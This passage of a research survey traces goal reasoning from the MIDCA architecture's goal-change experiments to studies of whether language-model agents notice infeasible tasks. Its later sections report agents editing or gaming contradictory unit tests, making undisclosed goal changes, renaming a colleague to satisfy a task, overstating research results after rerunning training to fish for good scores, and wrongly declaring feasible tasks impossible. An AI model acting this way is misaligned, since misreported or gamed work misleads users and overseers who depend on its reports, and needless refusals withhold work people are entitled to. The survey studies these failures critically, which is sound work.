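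The metacognitive cycle treats the missing explanation as a reasoning failure and retrieves a stored pattern for such failures. In this case, the pattern identifies the cause as incomplete knowledge of the spray action, so the cycle adopts the goal of learning a better model of that action. A learning program then compares examples from failed plans and infers, for instance, that spraying a cell also affects the cell to its north. MIDCA adds this effect to its description of the action.

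An agent can learn that a goal it had considered achievable is impossible. In one of the garden layouts, the agent cannot kill a particular invasive plant from any permitted position without also killing a native one. Before learning, the planner finds a plan that seems to kill the invasive plant and spare the native one. After learning, it can recognize that the two goals conflict, and the agent has to give up one of them. Cox and colleagues report that the learning agent can therefore reject harmful goals.

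They tested it on problems with 1 to 20 goals, running 2,000 random trials for each of two mixtures of plants. The learning agent achieved more of its goals than a standard planner did. Its lead was larger when 75% of the plants were native than when 60% were, because native and invasive plants were next to each other more often in the 75% mixture.

The standard planner neither learned nor reasoned about its goals, so the experiment can't separate the value of metacognition from that of learning. An agent that learned the effects of herbicide in some other way might have done as well. Cox and colleagues consider comparing against such an agent problematic, because they regard deliberate learning as a form of metacognition.

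### Another goal or a new one

The mortar agent had no competing operation to consider, but an underwater vehicle that meets an obstacle could select another goal from its agenda or form a new goal to deal with the obstacle. Kondrakunta, Gogineni and colleagues (2021) developed an algorithm for this choice in *The Rational Selection of Goal Operations and the Integration of Search Strategies*. They tested it in a simulation of Gray's Reef, the marine sanctuary also used for the tests of goal delegation.

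The vehicle has 600 time units to survey 25 cells and report hot spots, places with many tagged fish. Each attached remora halves the vehicle's speed, but the vehicle can shake remoras off by moving backwards. Besides currents, it can meet blockades, which close the way between some neighbouring cells.

The vehicle's agent follows its plan until an observation doesn't match what it expected. It then does the following:

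1. It forms a goal that responds to the surprise.
2. It selects a goal from those already on its agenda.
3. It lists all the goals that the surprise affects.
4. If the selected goal is on this list, it pursues the new goal. Otherwise it pursues the selected goal.

A remora slows every survey, whichever goal the agent selects, so the agent removes it first. A blockade affects only the surveys beyond it. If another neighbouring cell is open, the agent goes there without stopping to investigate.

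This rule considers only the selected goal, which can be a mistake. Suppose the truck's refrigeration fails at North, where there is ice. The new goal is to restore cooling, and the selected goal is to deliver East's crates. The truck can still reach East before the load warms up, so the failure doesn't affect the selected goal and the truck leaves without the ice. When it finishes at East at 10:45, the failure does affect the next goal, which is to deliver South's crates. The ice is now 45 minutes away, and South's crates will be warm before the truck can fetch it.

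The published algorithm also adds the new goal to the agenda only if the agent decides to pursue it immediately. If the agent prefers the selected goal, the procedure does not store the new one, so the truck's agent would have no record at East that it had considered packing ice.

Kondrakunta and colleagues point out that near the end of a mission, surveying one more cell slowly can be better than spending the remaining time removing a remora. But in their worked example, a remora affects every survey goal, so the agent would always remove it. To act differently near the deadline, the agent would need to account for the remaining time when testing which goals the remora affects.

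### Results from the simulated reef

Kondrakunta and colleagues first measured how much forming goals helps the agent. They ran three search strategies on reefs with four or five hot spots, 300 times each, with remoras as the only hazard. They scored the results by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of reported hot spots that are real) and recall (the share of real hot spots that are reported). Letting the agent form the goal of removing remoras raised F1 from 0.223 to 0.671 for one strategy, from 0.293 to 0.508 for another, and from 0.241 to 0.702 for a combination of the two.

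They then compared their algorithm with two fixed policies, one that always prioritized selecting another goal and one that always prioritized forming a new goal. This time the reef had one hot spot, and each agent ran 100 trials, each from a different starting place, so recall is the share of trials in which the agent found the hot spot.

| Hazards | Result | Always select | Always form | Algorithm |
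|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remoras and currents | hot spots found | 62 | 67 | 84 |
| Remoras and currents | F1 | 0.760 | 0.766 | 0.908 |
| Remoras, currents and blockades | hot spots found | 54 | 65 | 79 |
| Remoras, currents and blockades | F1 | 0.697 | 0.765 | 0.872 |

The algorithm found the hot spot in 14 to 25 more trials than the fixed policies did, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. All the agents classified at least 98% of cells correctly, but this figure means little because only one of the 25 cells was a hot spot. An agent that never reported a hot spot would still classify 96% of cells correctly.

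The fixed policies make this a better test than the mortar experiment, because both could respond sensibly to surprises. However, the results don't fully match the reasoning behind the algorithm. Blockades should favour selecting another goal, since the vehicle can usually go elsewhere. Yet when blockades were added, the result fell by eight hot spots for the policy that always selects another goal, and by only two for the policy that always forms a goal. With 100 trials per agent, that difference could be due to chance, but it leaves unclear why the algorithm did better.

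The agents also relied on rules about where and how to search, which a human expert had written after studying earlier results from the same simulated reef. Under one rule, a vehicle that can't finish all its surveys abandons the remaining cells and searches the region as a whole. This goal change resembles what Cox and Veloso call abstraction, because one goal about a large area replaces several about its parts. The experiment didn't measure this rule's effect separately, and the algorithm chose only between selecting and forming goals.

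Kondrakunta and colleagues describe a case in which goal change would help more directly. The vehicle's detection range for tagged fish depends on water conditions. When the range is long, the vehicle could save time by changing its goal from a dense search to a sparse one, and it could change back when the range is short. The researchers left this for later work. Their team regularly sends real vehicles to Gray's Reef, but at the time those vehicles used only the lower-level control software. The agents that reasoned about goals had run only in simulation.

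### Rules that include goal change

In 2022, Kondrakunta and colleagues published rules that added goal change to the agent's options. After a harmful surprise, the agent estimates three things.

The agent first rates the effects of the surprise as high or low. It searches its memory for similar cases to judge the effect on its goals, and rates the effect as high if it has never met such a surprise. It also keeps a health score that starts at 100, with a separate formula for each kind of damage. Fire damage, for example, grows as eᵗ, which passes 100 in less than five units of time. Finally, it estimates how often the surprise is likely to recur. An expert sets the thresholds that turn the health and recurrence numbers into "high" or "low".

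It then ranks the goals involved by type, putting those that respond to a crisis first, those that preserve the agent or its resources second, and ordinary tasks last.

Last, it estimates whether it has enough resources to achieve more than 85% of its goals. This threshold has odd effects when there are few goals. An agent with six goals needs enough resources for all of them, because five would be only 83%, but an agent with seven can miss one and still reach 86%.

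The agent goes through these rules in order:

- If any effect is high and resources are sufficient, it forms a new goal.
- If all effects are low and resources are sufficient both for selecting another goal and for changing the current one, it chooses the operation whose goal has the higher priority.
- If the two goals have the same priority, it chooses the operation that needs fewer resources.

Kondrakunta and colleagues add a fourth rule as an example of how to extend the list. If resources are insufficient, the agent delegates.

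These rules handle the truck with ice better than the 2021 algorithm does. A cooling failure the agent has never encountered counts as high, and the agent can serve every clinic if it has the ice. It therefore forms the goal of restoring cooling and packs the ice before leaving.

Without ice, however, the truck can deliver to only two of the three clinics as requested, or 67%, so its resources are insufficient and the fourth rule applies. Delegation would be right if North had a spare van. If there is no van, none of the published rules applies. The second and third rules consider goal change only when the agent also has enough resources to select another goal unchanged. But Cox and Veloso's main reason for changing a goal was that the agent lacked the resources for the original goal and had enough for a weaker one. The published list contains only some of the agent's rules, so others may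 have covered this case.

The worked example also conflicts with the stated method. The vehicle meets a blockade for the first time, which under that method should count as high and lead the vehicle to form the goal of inspecting the blockade. Instead, the agent rates all the effects as low and selects another cell to survey. This may well be the better response, but the agent could have chosen it only if someone had already supplied a case about blockades.

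### What the larger trials measured

Kondrakunta and colleagues tested the rules in the reef simulation and in a construction version of the blocks world. The reef had hot spots in its four corners. The team ran 300 reef trials, using 100 starting places and three random seeds. In the construction tests, the agent had 100 units of time to build five to ten towers, each one to seven blocks high, while an arsonist set fire to towers and a thief stole blocks. The team ran 2,000 construction trials for each kind of agent.

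They compared four agents. One ignored every surprise, one chose among the operations at random, and one followed the rules. The fourth worked in a world without surprises, as an upper bound on performance. In both domains, the agent that ignored surprises did worst. The random agent did better but eventually ran out of resources, and the agent with the rules gradually caught up with the fourth. They plotted the percentage of goals achieved over time but gave no table of scores.

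Kondrakunta and colleagues found the same order in an earlier, smaller version of the work, presented at a workshop in 2021. They used 30 construction trials per agent, towers of at most five blocks and a reef with a single hot spot. The later trials make it much less likely that the construction result was due to chance.

The baselines in the 2022 trials were weak. One agent ignored surprises and the other chose at random, and a designer wouldn't seriously consider either. The trials left out the fixed policies from the other 2021 experiment, which would have been more informative baselines. An agent that always formed a new goal after a surprise might have performed nearly as well as the one with the rules, particularly in the construction domain, where catching the arsonist removes the source of the fires.

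The trials also provide little evidence about goal change itself. For the construction domain, Kondrakunta and colleagues describe a choice between forming the goal of catching a criminal and continuing to build. They don't report how often the agent changed a goal, how well it would have done without that operation, or whether a relaxed goal still counts as achieved. If it did, an agent that built a wobbly tower instead of a sturdy one would get full credit, and the percentage of goals achieved would not reflect the difference. The mortar score avoids this problem because it gives fewer points for the weaker tower.

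### From MIDCA to language agents

*From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, a July 2026 review that compares MIDCA's design with agents built on language models, emphasizes that MIDCA's metacognitive cycle can change how the agent reasons. The review argues that a log, an evaluator or a guardrail cannot do this unless its diagnosis can select a different reasoning process while the agent is working. In the tower example, the agent would not have built the tower if its monitor had only recorded the missing plan.

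Many language agents keep their task as text that one component passes to another. According to the review *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, this text doesn't work as an intention unless the system also records why the commitment is still active and which events permit the agent to continue, delegate, suspend or abandon it. MIDCA's designers wrote the triggers for such decisions by hand. A language agent given an impossible task in ordinary words often has no such trigger, so it has to recognize the problem itself.

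## 2023 to 2026: Whether language-model agents notice that a task cannot be done

MIDCA's tower-building agent relaxed its goal because its planner had returned no plan. Most language-model agents have no separate planner that could fail this way. The user writes the task in ordinary words, and software called the harness puts them in the model's context, which is all the text the model reads before it writes its next action. The context also includes general instructions, a list of tools and a record of earlier steps. The harness carries out the action, adds the result to the context and runs the model again.

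A language model can always write another plausible action, whether or not the task is possible, so the agent stops only if the model writes that it is stopping. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) follows a typical convention, instructing a Claude Sonnet 4.6 agent to write "[INFEASIBLE]" if it decides that a task is infeasible. The harness looks for this pattern and ends the task. The label records the model's opinion and, unlike a planner's exhaustive search, does not prove that the task is impossible.

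### Four kinds of infeasible task

A task is infeasible if nobody could complete it as stated in the environment where the agent receives it. The examples in the table come from tests in *Just Do It!?* (Shayegani, Hines and colleagues, 2025), *Do Agents Know What They Can't Do?* (Cheng, Cai and colleagues, 2026) and *Agentic Self-Awareness* (Chen, Hayashi and colleagues, 2026).

| Kind | Example | Source | Version for the truck | Goal states |
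|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible in principle | crop an image to −400 × −500 pixels | Shayegani and colleagues | drive from East to South in five minutes | none that any action could reach |
| Missing tool or permission | make a payment without a payment tool | Cheng and colleagues | unload into a locked storeroom without the key | out of reach until someone supplies what is missing |
| Contradictory | protect confidential files by giving everyone full access | Shayegani and colleagues | deliver by noon but unload after 13:00 | none |
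| False premise | recover eleven records when only five ever existed | Chen and colleagues | deliver South's fifth crate when it has four | unclear until someone corrects the request |

The kinds overlap, since a request to find a YouTube video uploaded 46 years ago is impossible and also rests on the false premise that YouTube existed then. The differences still affect what should happen next. Someone can supply a missing key, which makes it an excuse in Göbelbecker and colleagues' sense, but only the user can decide which half of a contradiction to give up. A contradiction may also be visible in the request before the agent starts work, whereas the agent usually has to open the database to learn that six of the eleven records never existed.

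An agent can fail to recognise that a task is infeasible (a miss) or report that a feasible task can't be done (a false alarm). Any instruction that makes an agent more likely to stop will probably reduce misses and increase false alarms.

### Early results, from websites to block towers

*WebArena* (2023) tested agents on working copies of common kinds of website and included some impossible tasks. When a sentence in the instructions said that a task might be impossible, GPT-4 wrongly gave up on 54.9% of the feasible ones. Without this hint, it did better on feasible tasks but recognised fewer of the impossible ones, though still 44.44%.

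Planning problems produced the opposite pattern. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues tested o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, on 100 unsolvable and 600 solvable problems. It recognised 27% of the unsolvable blocks-world problems and raised no false alarms on the solvable ones. Earlier models had generally scored 0% on both measures because they almost never called any problem impossible. The prompt wording may have contributed, since a prompt for unsolvable problems in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) asked for only a sequence of actions, and a model had to disobey it to give the right answer.

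Models have since become much better planners, and by 2025 the best were competitive with dedicated planning programs, according to *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025). But a model that is good at finding plans may still fail to notice when none exists. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) used 50 planning tasks, including ten unsolvable ones made by slightly changing solvable tasks, for example by removing the only truck in the destination city. The instructions explained how to declare a task unsolvable, and a hidden formal model determined whether the answer was right.

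GPT-4o solved 31 of the 40 solvable tasks when it reasoned step by step first, but recognised only three of the ten unsolvable tasks as unsolvable. Across four models and nine ways of running them, the agents recognised 8.9% of unsolvable tasks and wrongly judged a solvable task unsolvable once in 1,440 attempts. The researchers deliberately chose older models without built-in reasoning, so the results reflect an earlier generation of models than the study's date suggests.

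### When giving up earns points

Computer-use agents operate ordinary desktop programs through screenshots, mouse and keyboard. The best-known test for them is OSWorld (2024). According to the research group Epoch AI, about 8% of its 361 tasks are impossible by design, usually because they ask for something the application doesn't support. *AnyAct* (2026) reports that an agent scores one point on these tasks if its final action is FAIL, and none otherwise. *Windows Agent Arena* (2024), a similar test for Windows, also counts recognising an infeasible task as a success.

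He, Jin and Liu (2025) pointed out in *Efficient Agent Training for Computer Use* that an agent that always answers FAIL gets a perfect score on infeasible tasks without using the computer. Their results on OSWorld, which they count as 339 feasible and 30 infeasible tasks, suggest that the problem is real. The open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B completed 4.4% of the feasible tasks and scored 86.7% on the infeasible ones, so about 26 of its 41 successes came from answering FAIL. After He and colleagues trained it to use computers, its score rose to 10.9% on feasible tasks and fell to 63.3% on infeasible ones.

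An agent can also get credit for an infeasible task by running out of steps. According to *OS-Symphony* (2026), most computer-use agents output "fail" on these tasks only when they reach the step limit. Such an answer is no better evidence that a task is impossible than a planner's timeout. He and colleagues removed all infeasible tasks from their revised Windows test, so agents can no longer get credit this way, but the test also no longer measures whether they recognize such tasks. They suggested that future tests could check the agent's reason for stopping.

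Shayegani and colleagues built a test called BLIND-ACT on OSWorld to study what they call blind goal-directedness, a tendency to pursue a goal regardless of feasibility, safety or context. Of its 90 tasks, 30 contain contradictory or infeasible requests, such as creating a 20,000 GB swap partition on a 54 GB disk. The other 60 involve harmful context or ambiguous instructions. A language model read each agent's reasoning and actions and judged whether the agent had intended to pursue the goal blindly and whether it had succeeded. On a sample of 48 runs, the judge agreed with human annotators 93.75% of the time.

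On the contradictory and infeasible tasks, the nine models showed blind goal-directedness in 87.4% of cases on average. Claude Opus 4 had the lowest rate, 70%, and GPT-5 had one of the highest, 96.6%. The agents fully carried out their intentions in only 28.9% of cases, partly because nearly half of these tasks are impossible to complete. The rest are contradictory but can be carried out, such as turning off the firewall to "enhance security".

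These rates probably overstate how often agents behave this way in ordinary use, because Shayegani and colleagues refined the tasks through pilot runs until they reliably produced the behaviour. BLIND-ACT also has no matching feasible tasks, so it can't measure false alarms, and an agent that refused everything would get the best possible score.

### Testing both sides in 2026

*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests every agent on 263 pairs of tasks. Each pair contains a task the agent should carry out and a version it should decline or ask about. The two versions differ by one change to the request, the tools or the environment. An agent scores only if it handles both correctly, so agents that always act or always refuse score 0%, and one that decides at random can't exceed 25%. For tasks that change something, such as sending an email, the agent is scored on both what it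 did and what it told the user.

The best of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled 59.5% of the pairs correctly, and Claude Opus 4.7 handled 59.4%. They reached almost the same score from opposite directions:

| Model | Acted when it should | Held back when it should | Both correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Mean of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

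An agent may also fail to act because it makes a mistake, so the first column doesn't measure only false alarms. Not all the tasks are infeasible, since some merely omit a detail or carry high stakes. The models averaged 67% on pairs where the agent lacked a necessary tool, 33% where the request contained conflicting constraints and 28% where the evidence conflicted. When the obstacle appeared only during execution, 74% of the failures came after the agent had seen it in a tool's output.

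Cheng and colleagues studied missing tools on a larger scale. They ran three strong models on existing tasks and removed the tools that every successful run had used, which produced 1,036 infeasible tasks. The instructions required each model to judge feasibility before starting and to write STOP if a necessary tool was missing. GPT-5.5 wrongly continued on 23.5% of tasks, averaged over the four collections the tasks came from, and the small open model Qwen3.5-9B did so on 73.9%. Continuing until the task failed used two to five times as many tokens (the units of text that determine the cost) as stopping early.

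Larger models were not always better at stopping. Within the Qwen3.5 family, larger models wrongly continued less often, but the largest Llama 3.1 model did so more often than the mid-sized one. Cheng and colleagues attribute this to differences in training. They found that the largest Llama tended to offer partial answers and conditional suggestions instead of clearly refusing.

Chen and colleagues also separated noticing an obstacle from acting on it. They altered tasks in Terminal-Bench, where agents work through a command line, and tested GPT-5.5 on 64 blocked tasks. It identified the obstacle in 54 of them (84.4%) but met the full standard in only 26 (40.6%). The full standard also required it to avoid inventing a result, formally abandon the task and give the correct reason. In the remaining 28 of those 54 tasks, it identified the obstacle but failed at least one of these other requirements.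 A test that records only the final action would count many of these cases as failures to notice the obstacle.

All three studies used models from spring 2026 or earlier, and the leading developers have since released stronger ones. The results therefore don't show how often the best agents of late 2026 fail to notice that a task cannot be done.

### When the label is wrong

These tests depend on each task being correctly labelled feasible or infeasible. To label a task infeasible, its author has to rule out every legitimate way to do it, including ones that use skills the author didn't expect the agent to have. Suppose a task is labelled infeasible because a video player has no command for splitting a file. An agent with access to a command line could split the file with another program. If the user wanted two files and didn't care how the agent made them, the task was feasible, but under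 OSWorld's rule the agent would score zero for completing it.

Cheng and colleagues had two annotators check 283 of their infeasible tasks, and the annotators confirmed that 268 (94.7%) were infeasible. The other 15 could be completed with a remaining tool. But the annotators considered only whether another tool could replace the missing ones, not whether a model could do the task by itself. In 91 of 100 runs the researchers inspected, the model had answered directly without calling any of the required tools. The researchers suspect that models had memorised answers from public test data. For some tasks, such as converting a unit, the model may not have needed the tool.

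It is unclear how often this happened. The paper lists 223 tasks that GPT-5.5 completed correctly despite the missing tools, but its reported rates imply that the model failed to stop on exactly 223 tasks. The list may therefore include every run that continued, even those that ended in failure.

The opposite error makes a correct report that a task can't be done look like a false alarm. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) audited failed runs from five benchmarks and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. In 10.7% the automatic check rejected acceptable work, and in 4.7% the task itself was broken. One supposedly feasible OSWorld task can't be completed on the published copy of the virtual machine, so an agent that said so would lose the point. *WebChoreArena* (2025) examined 229 WebArena tasks that three agents had all failed, and found errors in the descriptions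 or scoring of about 134.

Even with perfect labels, the proportion of infeasible tasks affects how useful an agent's reports are. Suppose an agent reports 90% of infeasible tasks and 10% of feasible ones as impossible. In a test with equal numbers of each, 90% of its reports are correct. If only 8% of tasks are infeasible, as in OSWorld, the agent correctly reports 72 out of 1,000 tasks and wrongly reports 92. Most of its reports are then false alarms, and a user who learned this would soon start ignoring them.

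### Improving recognition

The simplest method is to tell the agent to think about feasibility. When Shayegani and colleagues instructed agents to pause before each step and reflect on the context and their past actions, the rate of blind goal-directedness on BLIND-ACT's 90 tasks fell from 63.3% to 21.1% for Claude Opus 4 and from 84.4% to 44.4% for GPT-4.1. BLIND-ACT has no feasible counterparts to these tasks, so some of this improvement may have come with more false alarms on feasible tasks, as happened with WebArena's hint.

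Cheng and colleagues found that built-in reasoning reduced wrongful continuation by 14.6 percentage points in two mid-sized Qwen models but raised it from 40.0% to 44.7% in the largest. In that model, the longer reasoning tended to produce helpful suggestions about outside services instead of a decision to stop.

Having one model plan the task and list the capabilities required, and another carry out the plan, had a larger effect. With Qwen3.5-122B as planner and GPT-OSS-120B as executor, the rate of wrongly continuing fell to 2.6%. The choice of planner mattered much more than the choice of executor, which suggests that listing the required tools before acting reveals when one is missing. This comparison covers only infeasible tasks, so a planner that stopped too readily would also have scored well.

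Chen and colleagues measured that tradeoff directly. They ran two automatic searches that rewrote the harness, including its prompts and stopping rules, without changing the model. The first search rewarded only correct responses to blocked tasks, and the second also rewarded solving feasible ones. On Terminal-Bench, the first search raised correct responses from 45.3% to 93.8%, but this was measured on the same tasks it had used to choose the harness. The table shows results for simulated customer service in an online shop, where they also tested the harnesses on 32 new blocked tasks and 32 new feasible ones.

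| Harness | New blocked tasks handled correctly | New feasible tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.0% | 59.4% |
| Chosen for blocked tasks only | 25.0% | 28.1% |
| Chosen for both | 31.3% | 59.4% |

Rewarding the agent only for stopping halved its success on feasible tasks and did not improve its results on new blocked tasks. Rewarding it both for stopping and for completing feasible tasks preserved its success on feasible tasks, but the gain on blocked tasks was only two more successes in a single run, which could be chance. The agent abandoned none of the 11 new tasks in which the obstacle appeared only after work had begun, whichever of the three harnesses it used.

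In the shop, after one neutral request to reconsider, the agent corrected 57.9% of its wrong judgements about feasibility and reversed only 2.5% of its correct ones. The request led it to wrongly judge infeasible 3.5% of the feasible tasks it had first judged correctly. On Terminal-Bench, where the agent also had to abandon the task formally and give the right reason, the same request turned none of its failures into successes.

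## 2024 to 2026: What language-model agents do instead of the task they were given

An agent has to do something next whether or not it realizes that its task is infeasible. Suppose a language-model agent directs the delivery truck when the refrigeration fails at 9:45 and nobody has ice. The agent might stop, ask the dispatcher, or deliver something other than what the clinics requested. Most of these responses match a goal operation in earlier planning agents. But a language-model agent also writes the report that the dispatcher relies on to learn what happened, and it may not mention there that the goal changed.

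### Open and undisclosed changes

| What the truck's agent does | Closest operation | Open report | Report that doesn't disclose the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stops at North | abandonment | "I stopped because the task is impossible" | "My work is finished" |
| Asks the dispatcher | none until the answer comes | "Should South get warm crates or none?" | "May I go on to South?" |
| Serves East and skips South | retraction | "South got nothing" | "North and East have their crates" |
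| Takes warm crates to South | generalization | "South's crates arrived warm" | "All twelve crates have arrived" |
| Settles for any eight cold crates | erosion | "Eight of twelve arrived cold" | "The cold deliveries went well" |
| Leaves South's crates at East | substitution | "South's crates are at East" | "All twelve crates came off the truck cold" |

Asking someone which goal to pursue isn't on Cox's list of transformations. It resembles delegation, except that the agent hands over the choice of goal and still does the work itself. An agent can also keep its goal unchanged, which is the identity transformation, and fail to achieve it.

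A change is undisclosed if the user can't tell from the report that the goal has changed, whether or not the agent meant to hide it. Most of the reports in the last column are literally true. For example, all twelve crates have arrived, but a dispatcher who asked for cold crates will take the report to mean that they are cold.

The statement "All twelve crates arrived cold" would be false, and it corresponds to no goal operation, because it changes what the dispatcher believes but leaves the set of goal states alone. In the task from Chen and colleagues, a user wants eleven records, but only five ever existed. An agent that returns five and says so has openly retracted part of the goal. If it returns five without comment, the retraction is undisclosed, and if it invents six more, it has falsely claimed success.

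The timing of the report also matters. If the agent reports at 9:45 that it plans to take warm crates to South, the dispatcher can still object, but at 11:30 the same information only helps South decide what to do with the crates.

### Tests that contradict the specification

Programmers check code with unit tests, short programs that compare its output with an expected result. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered such tests so that no honest solution could pass them. The original tests came from LiveCodeBench, a collection of self-contained algorithm problems, and SWE-bench, a collection of repairs to real software projects.

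The "one-off" version of each task changes one expected result, so that a test might demand 3 where the specification implies 2. No program can then both meet the specification and pass the tests. The "conflicting" version adds a second test that expects a different result from the same input, so the tests also contradict each other. The SWE-bench set excludes any altered task that either the original repair or an empty one could pass. This left 349 tasks in each version, and LiveCodeBench supplied another 103.

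The instructions in the main experiments gave the specification priority over the tests. They told agents not to modify the tests, and to stop and explain if a test was flawed. An agent could therefore respond well by openly retracting the requirement that every test pass. Any agent that passed had either departed from the specification or edited the tests despite the instructions, so Zhong and colleagues call the pass rate the cheating rate.

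GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% (three of 103) of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. More capable models generally cheated more, although the newer Claude models cheated less than Claude Sonnet 3.7. Agents also cheated more often on tasks whose original versions were easy. This doesn't fit the explanation that agents game tests because they can't do the programming, though on a hard task even a shortcut may require understanding a lot of code.

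The cheating rate combines different changes of goal. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder cheated mainly by editing tests, while GPT-5 and o3 also often wrote code tailored to the tests. An agent that edits a faulty test breaks a rule, but it may still have kept the main goal and built what the specification describes. Claude Sonnet 3.7 once reversed a faulty check and explained why in a comment beside it, which at least partly disclosed the change. An agent that tailors its code to the tests has replaced the goal of meeting the specification with the goal of passing the tests, and the user gets a program that gives wrong answers.

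### Giving the agent a way to stop

Small changes to the instructions had large effects. The loosest prompt told agents to follow the specification and pass all the tests, which was impossible on these tasks because the tests contradicted the specification. A second prompt left out the demand to pass the tests. This should have made it clear that the specification took priority, yet GPT-5 and o3 still cheated on more than 85% of the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. With the strictest prompt, which told agents to stop and explain any flawed test, GPT-5's rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%.

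The strict prompt worked less well on SWE-bench. The harness normally returned the failed tests and kept the agent working for a fixed number of turns, so an agent couldn't end the task by stopping to explain the problem. Zhong and colleagues then let agents submit a phrase that flagged the task for a human and ended the run immediately.

| Conflicting SWE-bench tasks | GPT-5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
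|---|---|---|---|
| Looser prompt | 66% | not given | 55% |
| Strict prompt | 54% | 49% | 50% |
| Strict prompt and a way to stop | 9% | 12% | much smaller fall |

Giving the agents a way to stop reduced their performance on the original tasks relatively little. In classical terms, it gave them an abandonment operation that the harness recognized. It also came with an instruction to look for errors in the task, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from that instruction and how much from being able to stop.

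### Impossible tasks in system cards

Developers run similar tests and publish some results in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. Anthropic (2025) included a test called "Claude Code Impossible Tasks" in the card for Claude Opus 4, and later corrected the test's figures. Zhong and colleagues note that the card for the next version, Opus 4.1, doesn't describe how Anthropic built or scored its impossible tasks.

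*Reward Hacking* summarizes more recent hacking rates from Anthropic's April *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. Here "hacking" means getting credit for a task through a shortcut the user wouldn't accept.

| Impossible tasks | Instructions | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | no warning | 45.0% | 37.5% |
| Coding | warning against hacking | 37.5% | 20.0% |
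| Computer use | neutral | 24.0% | 13.3% |
| Computer use | warning against hacking | 31.6% | 3.8% |

Mythos Preview hacked less than Opus 4.6 in every row, and it hacked less with a warning in both kinds of task. Opus 4.6 hacked more often with the warning in computer use, so a developer can't assume that an instruction that works for one model will work for another. The rates also don't show what the agents did when they didn't hack. They might have reported the problem, delivered part of the work or run out of time, and the difference would matter to a user.

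*Reward Hacking* lists other behaviours that fit the table of responses. Silently reinterpreting a problem is an undisclosed change of goal, and fabricating input data can support a false claim of success. An agent that retries a failed action hundreds of times is applying the identity transformation without checking whether the goal is still achievable.

### The renamed colleague

An agent can also satisfy the wording of a goal without doing what the user wanted. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) tested agents in a simulated software company, where they browsed internal websites, wrote code and messaged simulated colleagues. The best agent completed 30% of the tasks by itself. One agent couldn't find the person it had to contact, so it renamed another user to stand in for that person.

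Whether this was a goal change depends on how one writes the goal. If the goal is "the agent has asked the user named Li" (an invented name), renaming someone Li and asking them achieves it, so the goal is unchanged and the agent has found a bad plan. If the goal is to ask the employee who has the necessary information, the agent has substituted another person. The user surely meant the second, since renaming a colleague doesn't give them Li's knowledge.

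Göbelbecker and colleagues ruled out a similar trick by barring excuses that contribute directly to the goal. The case is a single anecdote, so it shows that an agent can do this but not how often agents do.

### Overstated results on a difficult task

Agents also change tasks that are hard but feasible. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an October test by Epoch AI in which agents had to invent a method for the later stages of training a language model and beat a strong existing baseline with it. The task was feasible in principle, because human researchers had recently published such a method, SDPO. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which hadn't seen the SDPO paper, each got 3,000 hours of GPU time.

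The goal was to produce a new method that improved on the baseline. GPT-5.6 Sol made a small improvement, apparently by copying earlier methods. Owen and Bye estimated this improvement at 15% of SDPO's gain, after adjusting for slower training and excluding improvements that broke the terms of the task. In effect, Sol retracted the novelty requirement. It did not disclose the retraction, since its write-up described the method in detail but barely acknowledged the existing work.

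Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all, but its write-up claimed that it did. Fable 5 and Sol had both rerun nearly identical training runs, which makes a good score by luck more likely. For example, if a useless method has an even chance of beating the baseline in any one run, the best of five runs will beat it 97% of the time. In its working notes, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing and only for some measurements, and Sol's didn't mention them.

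These reruns show why a false claim of success is worse for a user than an undisclosed retraction. Sol's method still helps a little after the user discovers that it is old, but a user who discovers how Fable 5 got its score is left with nothing. Owen and Bye also had to check every result themselves, which removes much of the benefit of delegating research to an agent.

SDPO was probably in the training data of two newer models. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score with a partial reimplementation, without acknowledging that it had built on earlier work. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO, gave up after several negative experiments, and then presented a change with little effect as its main novelty. Abandoning SDPO was an ordinary change of plan, since the assignment allowed any legitimate route to a better training method. But overselling the replacement misled the reader about how well the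 final method met the goal.

### What a symbolic agent would have recorded

MIDCA's tower-building agent used a list of alternatives and triggers that a programmer had written in advance. It stored each change to its goal in memory, so an engineer can look up what the agent gave up and why.

A language-model agent usually has no such list, so it can find alternatives nobody anticipated, both helpful and harmful. It might suggest that a nurse from South meet the truck at East, although nobody put that option in a hierarchy of places or predicates. Renaming a user is just as inventive, but harmful.

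Formal goals alone wouldn't have prevented the renaming. A classical planner that had a rename action and the goal "the agent has asked the user named Li" would find the same plan and count it as a complete success. Its record would show no goal change because the goal stayed the same. To prevent the renaming, the designer would have to identify Li by something the planner can't alter, such as an employee number.

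If MIDCA relaxes a goal and nobody reads the record in its memory, the user is as uninformed as one whose language-model agent said nothing. The record does, however, let the user find out afterwards.

### Working out what the agent was trying to do

Anyone can compare a symbolic agent's goal formula before and after an operation. When a language-model agent departs from its instructions, the instructions usually remain unchanged in its context. Observers have to infer its goal from its behaviour, which often fits several goals.

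When an agent's program passes a test that contradicts the specification, the agent may have tried to follow the specification, failed, and settled for passing the test. That would be a goal change in Cox and Veloso's sense. The agent may instead have aimed to pass the test from the start, in which case its goal did not change. It may also have misread the specification.

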